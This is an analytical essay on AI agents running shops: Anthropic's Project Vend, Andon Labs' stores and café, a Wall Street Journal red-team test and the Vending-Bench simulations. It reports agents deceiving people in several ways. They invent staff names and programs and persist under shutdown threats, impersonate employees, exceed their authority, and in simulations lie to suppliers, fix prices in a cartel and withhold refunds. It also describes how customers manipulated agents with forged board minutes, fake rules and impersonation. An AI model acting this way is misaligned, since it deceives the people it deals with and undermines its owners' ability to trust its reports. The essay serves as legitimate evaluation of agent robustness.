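Claudius could also be suspicious of the wrong people. On March 31 it hallucinated a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons, to sign its contract, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. No customer gained from any of this, but an agent that takes customers' pleas for discounts at face value and is willing to drop its only restocking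 service over an imaginary colleague is bad at judging whom to trust, not simply too trusting.

### Seven machines and an invented board

Project Vend's first phase involved one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in one office. Andon Labs' safety report from August 2025 covers agents running on six models, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Andon Labs found all of its agents very sycophantic, so the weakness wasn't limited to Claude Sonnet 3.7.

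Some of these agents gave discounts against explicit instructions, which also weakens the excuse that Claudius may never have been told to hold firm. Every model call includes the standing instructions, so these agents had both the rule and the customer's request in context when they granted the discount.

One agent went further and created its own board of directors, with a customer it trusted as chairman. Andon Labs mentions this in half a sentence and doesn't explain what the chairman did, so perhaps nothing came of it. But it could be worse than a discount, which costs the shop money once, because an agent that regards a customer as its chairman may treat everything that customer asks for as an order.

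The people behind the $5 MacBooks needed the authority of an existing employee, so they copied one's Slack profile. The agent had no good way to tell they were impostors, and a human in its position might have made the same mistake. But a human shopkeeper would probably have questioned the price whoever asked for it. So the missing identity check explains why the agent listened to them, but only partly why it agreed to the price.

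In another case, a customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million for new language-processing algorithms. The agent, whose job was to sell snacks, wrote an email asking MIT's computer science laboratory about licensing terms and introduced itself as a business-to-business services company with a client. A human reviewer at Andon Labs stopped the email, as the human purchasing step had stopped the MacBooks.

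Customers in these offices received much less than the agents agreed to give them. For example, one agent agreed to sell a car for $1 during a "happy hour" promotion, but it later cancelled the promotion's orders.

Asking the agents about their choices wouldn't help much. A member of Andon Labs' staff asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, who made sure its prices were fair. The agent described a pricing and finance team with four roles. When he asked for their names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no actual names, then gave him four.

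An agent running on GPT-5 described a nonexistent program that filled an Amazon cart for a human to approve, and it stuck to the story through several rounds of questions and a threat of shutdown. According to Andon Labs, nearly all the deception it found involved the agent inventing something to please the person it was talking to. In both of these conversations, that person worked for the firm that ran the agent. An owner who asks such an agent why its margins are low may therefore get a reassuring but false answer.

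Andon Labs had better evidence than the agents' own accounts. Its staff could read almost every conversation with customers, and it used other models to look for misbehaviour. To save money, the company gave these models only a short stretch of messages at a time, and they often couldn't check whether an agent was telling the truth. It also occasionally exported the agents' histories and had a reasoning model search them for longer-running problems.

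The report describes only a few attempts to manipulate the agents, though there were several on most days at every site and probably hundreds in total. It doesn't give a success rate for any model, so it is good evidence that customers can get agents to break explicit rules, but almost no evidence of how often they succeed or which model resists them best.

### Bargaining with Luna in public

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unlike in earlier trials, the agent's customers didn't have to work at an AI company. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Customers tell Luna what they want to buy over a corded phone and pay on a tablet.

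At least one customer got a free sweatshirt from Luna, the AI running the store, after asking for a discount in return for making a YouTube video about the store, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. When an NBC News reporter tried the same approach with a candle, Luna declined.

The sweatshirt may have been a reasonable deal. Shops often give products to people who will advertise them, and a sweatshirt is cheap advertising if the video appears and people watch it. If the customer never meant to make a video, they exploited the shop. The customer had asked only for a discount, so the shop also gave more than was requested.

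These two conversations are about the closest the real shops come to a repeated trial, but they are only a rough match because the customer and the product both changed. A reporter was also offering publicity that the shop would probably get anyway, so a shrewd manager might have given the same two answers. An agent whose answers vary at random from one call to the next might also have given them.

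Elliot Lee, a San Francisco resident, visited the store to test Luna's limits. He tried to negotiate over a $75 hoodie and find out how Luna set its prices. He told Axios, in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, that the agent held up better than he had expected. It wouldn't reveal its margins, referred him to an "assistant" for some questions, and didn't lower the hoodie's price.

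Claudius would quite likely have given Lee a discount code. Lee's visit is weak evidence that newer models are harder to push around, though they may be. He was speaking on a phone in a shop, while Claudius's customers typed in Slack and could take as long as they liked. The agent also detected during the visit that a reporter was in the store, and displayed a note about it on the touchscreen. The instructions and tools had changed along with the model, too. Showing that the model made the difference would require putting Sonnet 3.7 on the same phone and having Lee ask again.

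The setting affects how often people try to exploit an AI shopkeeper. In iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, a visitor describes considering a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its rules, but feeling awkward about doing it as the only customer in the shop, with two employees listening. In Anthropic's office, social pressure probably encouraged such attempts, because getting a free tungsten cube out of Claudius made a good story to tell colleagues. If Luna gives away less than Claudius did, part of the reason may be that fewer people feel comfortable asking.

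One employee, who kept arriving late, also benefited from Luna's leniency. For months Luna gave the worker warnings and extra training but took no contractual action, before finally recommending dismissal. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Andon Labs guarantees its employees' pay, so the firm bore the cost. This was exploitation if the worker knew that Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy and took advantage of it, but nobody has reported evidence of that, and people turn up late for human managers too.

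Some customers were badly served. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs in June. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty wasn't authorized to take payment. They then spent about two weeks emailing the agent, which sent broken payment links and contradictory instructions, and sometimes didn't reply. According to The Next Web, the mugs arrived broken. A shop that holds firm on prices can still lose money if it can't complete ordinary sales.

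### The interests behind the stories

Most of this evidence reaches the public through companies that benefit from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except as marketing for the startup behind it, and admits that his own article helps with that marketing. A store employee told Axios that they weren't pushing sales and just wanted to see what went right and wrong.

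Andon Labs also has an audience among the AI developers whose models it tests. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used one of Andon Labs' benchmark results to take a public dig at Anthropic. Both amusing failures and impressive successes are therefore useful publicity for the company.

These stories are more likely to be selective than false. Andon Labs published the flaw in its Slack integration even though the flaw was its own mistake. But a free tungsten cube makes a better anecdote than a hundred bags of chips sold at full price, and a reader who hears only about the cube will overestimate how often customers exploit the agent.

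Journalists can disagree about whether a business is succeeding. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS headlined its article *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, while Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, described the agent as driving the café out of business.

A single well-documented case can show that something is possible. We can know without a control group that Andon Labs' agents gave discounts they had been told not to give. Almost any further claim, such as that the agents do worse than people would, needs a comparison, and no human shopkeeper has run one of these machines while several customers a day tried to trick them for fun. Most people would surely refuse to sell a car for $1, but it is less clear how many free snacks a friendly person would give the same colleagues over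 a month.

### Losses without an exploiter

Landymore's headline was closer to the accounts. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, opened the café in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. Within a month it had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of the budget, which Andon Labs hoped was mostly setup costs. PBS's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* reports that human baristas make and serve the coffee, while the agent oversees almost everything else, including hiring and stock.

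The agent's own decisions caused most of the losses that Andon Labs and reporters described that spring. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's list. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

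Suppliers profited from some of this. Mona placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours and, PYMNTS reports, wasted $106 on delivery fees alone. But the supplier only had to deliver what Mona ordered. It would have been exploiting Mona if it had noticed the pattern and encouraged it, for example by sending a reminder to reorder each time a delivery went out. An agent that orders this often would be an attractive target for such tactics.

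Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the agent's limited context window. She said that once the record of an old order drops out of the window, Mona completely forgets what it has ordered. This fits the repeated orders well, and including a list of recent purchases in every call might prevent many of them. But it doesn't explain the eggs, which Mona ordered during the first week of stocking the café because of a false belief about the kitchen, or the canned tomatoes, which it bought as a deliberate response to a known problem.

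Luna made similar mistakes in San Francisco. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that in April Luna got the staff schedule so wrong that the shop had to close for three days, which may well have cost it more than the sweatshirt did. The founders were impressed by the employee handbook Luna had written, but less so by its memory.

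The agents sometimes caused trouble for the people they dealt with. When Mona made a mistake in an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. Willison objects that these suppliers and officials never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a human should approve any action that affects outsiders. Andon Labs already had humans approve purchases at its office machines, but that check mainly protected the company's own money.

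According to PYMNTS, Mona impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department. The people behind the $5 MacBooks used the same trick.

By November the café's main problem was a lack of customers. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. These serious losses did not require anyone to deceive Mona. The lack of customers also left few opportunities to find out how Mona would handle someone who tried.

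Newer models have run into the same difficulty. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test that Andon Labs published in December 2026, models come up with their own business ideas and try to earn money from the public. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards and advertising budgets, and had to offer easy refunds, which a dishonest customer could in principle have abused.

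All 15 businesses lost money. One that sold funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, and a Christmas business called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average result, a loss of $89 per business. It sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Over 77 hours, a ranking by profit mostly favours the agent that spends the least, and an agent with no customers also avoids any losses they might cause.

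## Project Vend before and after its repairs, and the newsroom test

Anthropic's office shop is one of the few where the same people dealt with an AI shopkeeper before and after its owners tried to repair it. The shop lost money in the first phase, in spring 2025. By December 2025, when Anthropic reported on the second phase, losing weeks had become rare. The shopkeeper, Claudius, had by then named the business Vendings and Stuff and was also running a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

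Anthropic had replaced the model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It hadn't trained either new model to run a shop or added special defences against customers who tried to trick them. All the other repairs were to the scaffold.

### What changed in the shop

| Repair | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Customer records, in the kind of software sales departments use | Losing track of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries |
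| Purchase cost always visible in the inventory | Selling stock for less than it cost |
| A web browser and deeper online research | Poor information about suppliers, prices and delivery |
| Payment links, so that customers pay before the shop orders | Customers who leave the shop to bear the cost of their orders |
| A required check of price and delivery time before each quote | Low prices and optimistic delivery dates made up on the spot |
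| Firmer instructions | Unwise discounts |
| Clothius, a separate agent for custom merchandise | One agent handling T-shirt designs as well as snacks |
| Seymour Cash, a manager agent | Indiscriminate discounts and too many free items |

The simplest of these repairs let Claudius always look up what it had paid for an item in stock. That makes an accidental loss, like the one on the metal cubes, less likely, but the agent can still ignore the cost. For example, the shop sold hats with its own brand name very cheaply, and Anthropic isn't entirely sure why.

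Payment links protect the shop even if the agent is a poor judge of people. Someone who orders a tungsten cube as a joke and then loses interest has already paid for it. But prepayment doesn't help if the agent has agreed to a bad price.

Anthropic counts instructing Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before answering a product request among its most effective changes. Claudius used to answer immediately, with a price that was too low and a delivery date that was too early. After the change, prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

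Anthropic describes this as rediscovering bureaucracy, and compares procedures to an institution's memory. The comparison fits a shopkeeper agent because a procedure in the standing instructions is included in every model call, while the record of last week's loss may not be. The check may also have made Claudius harder to haggle with, since a customer now had to argue against a supplier's actual price, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

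Claudius still could not pay for things itself, so a human saw every purchase before it went through.

Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, described another change in an interview with the podcast Latent Space. A single agent had been switching between perhaps ten Slack conversations, each about a different order. They split it into parallel branches, each with the context of its own conversation and some shared memory, so that customers still seemed to be talking to one Claudius. This should reduce mix-ups between orders. It could also let a customer refused by one branch try again with another that has no record of the refusal, though neither founder mentions anyone doing so.

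Clothius made T-shirts, socks and other items to order, and its most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's logo. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* puts the profit margin at over 40% for the stress balls and the loss at about 50% for the hats, based on Anthropic's charts. Tungsten cubes had caused the worst losses of the first phase, but Clothius made money on some kinds of them. That became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself, so the improvement was partly due to better equipment.

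Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from that of Claudius, which could concentrate on food and drink.

### Seymour Cash

The manager agent was supposed to supply the toughness that Claudius lacked. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs therefore instructed the manager to always put profit first.

Seymour could set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report to Seymour in a Slack channel where the two agents discussed strategy. In one message, Seymour wrote that it had to approve all financial decisions and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. If The Decoder's reading of the chart is right, even the successful stress balls may have sold below that margin.

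The same message listed the quarter's revenue as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, but gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The mistake probably did no harm, but Seymour's main job was keeping track of the money.

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer. It also approved about eight requests for every one it refused:

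approval rate = 8 ÷ (8 + 1) ≈ 89%

With more than 100 refusals, that means more than 800 approvals.

Seymour, the manager, approved 89% of requests, so its refusals probably don't explain the 80% drop in discounts. Suppose the shop gave 100 discounts a month before Seymour and 20 afterwards. At that approval rate, the 20 discounts came from 22 or 23 requests. Seymour's refusals would then explain two or three of the missing discounts, and the rest would be missing because Claudius never asked for them.

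This calculation assumes that Seymour treated discounts like any other request, but Anthropic doesn't break down the figures by type. If Seymour refused most discounts and approved most refunds, its refusals mattered more than the calculation suggests. Claudius may also have asked less often because it knew it had to ask, in which case having a manager helped even without refusals. But firmer instructions could have had the same effect without a manager.

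Meanwhile, the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that both gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. These increases can easily offset the savings from fewer discounts. On a $4 snack, a 25% discount costs the shop $1 and a full refund costs it $4, so 20 extra refunds cancel out the savings from refusing 80 discounts.

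Some of the extra refunds may have been reasonable. The shop was growing, and Anthropic doesn't say whether refunds rose faster than sales. The payment links could also have increased refunds by themselves, because customers who pay in advance can ask for their money back when an order falls through. The figures don't separate refunds for undelivered orders from refunds to customers who were exploiting the shop.

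According to Backlund, Seymour was very strict at first. Then Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held much the same view on whatever they were discussing. A customer with a sad story therefore didn't need to persuade Seymour, because Claudius would argue the customer's side.

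Petersson guesses that both agents were still helpful assistants underneath, however hard the instructions pushed one of them towards profit. When they talked for hours, he suggests, their context windows filled up with each other's messages instead of news from the shop, and they drifted back to the behaviour they had learned in training. Nobody has reported an experiment that tests this hypothesis, but it fits an episode from the second phase, when the staff woke up to find that the agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". After 12 hours and 47 minutes, Seymour was celebrating $527 in revenue and an infinite pipeline across four continents, although the shop operated on only two.

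Anthropic concludes that the manager, Seymour, wasn't much help and may have been a hindrance, and that the shop may have become profitable in spite of it. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. More forceful instructions eventually stopped the night-time conversations and other problems.

The arrangement seems to work better with newer models. Backlund said that Seymour now takes on new projects, such as a mystery box it plans to sell, while Claudius handles daily requests and is less likely to quote prices that are too low. They still have trouble coordinating. Seymour once ordered Claudius to leave a purchase alone, but Claudius had already started the checkout and posted that the order was complete just below Seymour's message. Seymour replied that this was the third time and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

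### What still worked on the agents

Anthropic found that Claudius had become much better at dealing with customers acting in good faith, but people who tried to trick it still often succeeded.

A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour called the idea brilliant. It had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed fixing the price at $0.65, the midpoint, for 400 pounds, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop.

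The shop would have lost $60 if onions had reached $0.80, and gained $60 if they had fallen to $0.50. The bet wasn't obviously bad, but the shop was taking on someone else's risk without charging for it. A customer with good reason to expect a price rise could have exploited this. Nothing suggests that the engineer had such a reason, and the real problem was that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans this kind of contract in the United States. When another employee pointed this out, Seymour cancelled the plan and apologised.

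Neither Claudius nor Seymour objected to the contract, though both had the chance. The quick cancellation suggests they didn't know the law or didn't think of it. More customer records or a stricter manager wouldn't have fixed that.

Another employee told Claudius several people had been taking things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it didn't know who they were. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, it said the hire would need the CEO's approval anyway. The employee hadn't provided any evidence of theft, so a dishonest employee could have gotten the same offer by making up the story.

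One strange failure happened during Claudius's vote on what to call the new manager. According to Anthropic, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius believed this without any evidence. When the colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to take back control and give the job to Seymour.

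Petersson gave Latent Space a slightly different account. In it, one participant persuaded Claudius that he was talking to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, which then received 164,000 votes. Another convinced Claudius that the vote was about who should be the chief executive, got his friends to vote for him, and resigned the next day. The accounts differ on whether Claudius confused the name with the job or someone talked it into doing so. In both, Claudius counted votes that nobody had cast. Seymour wasn't yet in charge, so we can't tell from this episode whether a manager would have stopped it.

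Employees also tried to buy gold bars below market value. Gold is a riskier product for an easily exploited shop than tungsten cubes or stress balls, because it has a public price and is easy to resell. Anyone who buys a $1,000 bar for $900 can resell it for a profit of about $100, and so has a reason to do it again. The required price check should help, since the market price of gold is easy to look up. Anthropic reports the attempts but not whether any succeeded.

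Some of the employees' tricks cost the shop no money, such as getting Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. A permanent change like this is still a bad sign, because it shows that a customer could give Claudius a standing order, which only its principal should be able to do.

### The Wall Street Journal's turn

Anthropic's employees eventually tired of tricking Claudius, so the company let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try the setups from both phases. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the test from the customers' side.

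The experiment began in mid-November 2025 and lasted three weeks. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached, a touchscreen for payments and no locks or sensors. Joanna Stern, the paper's technology columnist, stocked it and recorded what was inside. Claudius started with a balance of $1,000.

| | First setup | Second setup |
|---|---|---|
| When | About the first week | The remaining two weeks or so |
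| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Manager | None | Seymour Cash |
| Purchases | A human had to approve each one | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 alone |

At first, only a few journalists could talk to Claudius, and it was strict with them. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", explained why cigarettes were unsuitable for an office vending machine, and raised concerns about selling underwear.

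Then the paper opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius responded by announcing an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", which it called an economic experiment. Everything in the machine would be free from noon to 2 p.m. the following Monday.

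The free period lasted much longer than two hours because of Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. The rule was fake, and even a real privacy rule would have had nothing to do with prices.

Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", as well as a live betta fish and several bottles of Manischewitz wine, and it gave them all away. It also told one journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her looking for it.

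Under this setup, Stern had to approve purchases, so she presumably let the PlayStation through. Human approval protects the principal only if the approver is on the principal's side. The same kind of check stopped the $5 MacBooks at Andon Labs' office machines because the person doing the checking wanted to protect the shop, whereas Stern was there to find out what Claudius would do.

After about a week, Anthropic switched to the second setup. Seymour ended the free promotion and waited for sales. For a while, Claudius turned down requests for lower prices and special orders.

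Long returned with forged documents. One appeared to prove that the business was a public-benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter, and that its mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also produced minutes of a board meeting that never took place, and named people from the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily halted all for-profit sales.

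At first, Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like an attempt to usurp its authority. Seymour sensibly told Claudius to get one of four named people to confirm that the meeting had happened, and to accept no instructions based on the minutes until then. But after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

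Claudius simply obeyed the fake identity rule, but here the agents recognised the fraud and chose a good way to check it, then didn't stick to that check. The Journal doesn't explain what changed Seymour's mind or report that any of the four people confirmed the meeting.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have broken down because its context window filled up, making it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. This could explain why an agent forgets instructions from two weeks earlier. It explains the forged minutes less well, since the agents had only just identified them as a likely fraud. Petersson's idea that two agents persuade each other seems to fit better, because Seymour gave in after a long exchange with Claudius. Settling the question would require the full log of that exchange or, better, a repeat of the trick with a fresh context window.

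Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, had reason to be pleased, because his team wanted people to break the system. He said that the model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. He also thought that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress.

### Hundreds of dollars or more than a thousand

The Journal's headline and the description of Stern's video, *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine*, put the loss at hundreds of dollars. But the article says Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red after the purchases of the PlayStation, the fish and the wine, before the new model and Seymour took over.

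Later accounts disagree about when the shop was about $1,000 in debt. Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, puts this at the end of the whole experiment, after Long's forged minutes. Patterson (2025), in *Anthropic's AI vending machine turns communist and gives everything for free*, puts it at the end of the first phase, which matches the Journal's order of events.

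The two loss figures most likely differ because the newspaper returned the PlayStation. A PlayStation 5 cost roughly $500 in the United States at the time. If the shop had lost a little over $1,000 by the end of the first week, that refund would have cut the loss to several hundred dollars. The second round of free snacks would have added to the loss, but probably by much less than the price of the console.

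This works only if "in the red" refers to the total loss. If it means the balance had fallen from $1,000 to more than $1,000 below zero, the shop had lost over $2,000, and one returned console wouldn't reduce that to the hundreds in the headline, so the first reading is more plausible. The Journal hasn't published the shop's accounts, so the exact final loss and each setup's share of it are unknown.

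Wilkins describes the experiment as a test of Anthropic's most advanced model, but all the famous purchases happened under the older Sonnet 3.7. The newer system's documented failure, giving away the stock, is also bad, but it happened after someone forged a board decision, which takes more work than asking for a PlayStation.

The $80 limit would also have kept Claudius from ordering a PlayStation on its own in the second setup, however persuasive the journalists were. So the lack of another such purchase doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would have refused to make one.

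### Too many changes at once

The repairs probably helped make the office shop profitable, but the figures can't show which ones helped, or how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

The Decoder describes heavy weekly losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September but doesn't say when the shop switched to it. The timing fits the theory that a better model caused the improvement, but it also fits several others. Seymour, the manager, mentioned the third quarter in a message about its revenue target, so it was probably at work before the steady profits began. The instructions were also getting firmer during those months, and the customers were getting bored. Anthropic acknowledges that it kept adjusting the system throughout and that the two phases weren't clearly separated.

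The customers' boredom is a particularly serious problem for the before-and-after comparison, because the number of discounts depends on how often people ask as well as how often the agent agrees. If employees ask half as often, the shop will give half as many discounts even if the agent hasn't improved. Anthropic itself says it helped that colleagues had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, though it adds that many had moved on to other tricks. Commenters on Hacker News also suspected boredom, and one suggested that employees had behaved better because their company wanted the experiment to succeed, though there's no evidence for that.

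The starting point was also unusually bad because of the large batch of tungsten cubes. Unless Claudius repeated that mistake, the following months would have looked better even with the old system. The profit figures also combine all the shops, so new machines and products could raise them even if Claudius remained just as easy to talk into a discount.

The newsroom test avoids some of these problems because the same journalists used the same machine within three weeks. But the model, the manager and the rules for purchases all changed at once. The journalists also had a week of practice before they used the second setup, and they knew that Claudius could be talked into giving everything away. If the new system had come first, Long might not have thought of forging board minutes, or might not have needed to.

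Even the apparent improvement between the setups is hard to measure. Long needed more than 140 messages to get her two-hour giveaway from the old system. Nobody has reported how many she needed for the coup, and a forged document may take less time to produce than a long argument about the Soviet Union, especially with an AI to write it. (The Journal describes the minutes as obviously AI-generated.)

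In 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists also tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose job was to buy supplies for a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Vendo refused to buy firearms, edible insects or marijuana. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff and presented the request as official, and Vendo rejected that too.

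This is encouraging, but it's a weaker test than Long's. Sonnet 3.7 had also refused requests for cigarettes and a PlayStation when only a few people were asking, and its resistance wore down over days of pressure. In Anthropic's office, Claudius had refused sensitive items but given away snacks. A forged letter asking for free crisps would therefore have been a better comparison.

Vendo did worse at keeping track of ordinary orders. It couldn't keep up with dozens of requests at once and recorded purchases it hadn't made, then rushed to order everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. Customer records were among the first repairs in Project Vend, but they are accurate only if the agent's entries are.

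To find out which repairs work, Anthropic would have to test them separately. It could run the old and new models, each with and without Seymour, and assign customers to the four shops at random. Adding the other main changes (the tools, the required check, the instructions and Clothius) makes six changes that can each be present or absent, or 64 possible versions of the shop. Each version would need several runs, because customers share their tricks and one successful story can empty a whole machine. No office has enough employees for that many runs.

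## Simulated vending businesses with dishonest suppliers and rivals

A simulation can repeat the same year of business with different models, which a real office can't. Andon Labs has tested more than 60 models on Vending-Bench 2, its simulated vending business. Each started with $500, a machine in San Francisco and suppliers that might try to cheat it. A simulated year costs $476 in model fees with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and each model usually gets only five or six runs.

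### The simulated year

The original Vending-Bench, from early 2025, tested whether a model could run a simple business for a long time. Backlund and Petersson found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model failed in some runs. Some agents misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Others got sidetracked and rarely recovered.

In the second version, the model plays Charles Paxton, who manages a machine for a company called Vendings and Stuff, the name Claudius had given its own business. According to the instructions, Paxton will get no help, and only the bank balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing.

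The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email and pays them. The goods arrive at a storeroom, and the agent moves them into the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The agent owes $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

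Andon Labs based the new difficulties on its experience with real machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or offer one deal and then try to switch to a worse one. Even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, a reliable supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand a refund at any time. To help it cope, the agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version.

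An honest supplier that charges as much as the agent will pay can cost it as much as a dishonest one. If a can of cola sells for $2, an agent that buys it for $0.75 makes $1.25, while one that buys it for $1.50 makes $0.50, so doubling the purchase price removes 60% of the profit. Andon Labs finds that the most successful models get good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for another supplier, and that they use their tools at a steady rate all year.

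In the Arena version, the competing agents can email one another, trade and make agreements, but each has its own score. An Arena score depends on who else is playing, so it can't be compared with a solo score or one from a different line-up. This matters because some models do much better in one version than in the other.

### Misplaced trust

GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, once paid a supplier that had gone out of business. Waiting for a reply before paying might have corrected its false belief about the supplier. At Andon Labs' office machines, a human would have had a chance to stop the payment, but the simulated agent controls its own money, so its mistakes directly cause losses.

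In an Arena game, the Chinese model GLM-5 posed as a teammate and got a rival to reveal its strategy. As with the copied Slack profile behind the $5 MacBooks, the victim was wrong about whose side the other party was on. But the rival gave up information, not goods, and a final bank balance doesn't measure what that information was worth.

The best evidence of what makes an agent easier to trick comes from comparing Claude models from before and after Anthropic changed how it trained them.

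### Claude gets better at bargaining

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished its solo runs with an average of $8,018, beating the record of $5,478 that Google's Gemini 3 had set. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else. It also invented competitors' prices to use in negotiations and withheld refunds.

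It was no more scrupulous with rivals. It sent them to expensive suppliers. Futurism reports that it also organised a price cartel in the Arena, which raised the price of bottled water to $3, and congratulated itself on the result.

Claude Opus 4.7 raised the solo record to $10,937 and behaved much the same way. It received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none.

Claudius had given colleagues discounts because they asked. These models were tougher traders, and they also exploited others. It's hard to say how much of their money came from lying. A false claim that wins 40% off is profitable, but a patient and honest negotiator might have got much of the same discount. The refunds probably mattered less, since even 300 refunds at $3 each would have cost only $900 over the year.

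### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026. On its highest effort setting, Max, its average solo balance was $2,992, less than a third of what Opus 4.7 had made.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with Opus 4.8, explains that part of Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model no longer showed the same misconduct in Vending-Bench, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve the model's business abilities while keeping its behaviour ethical.

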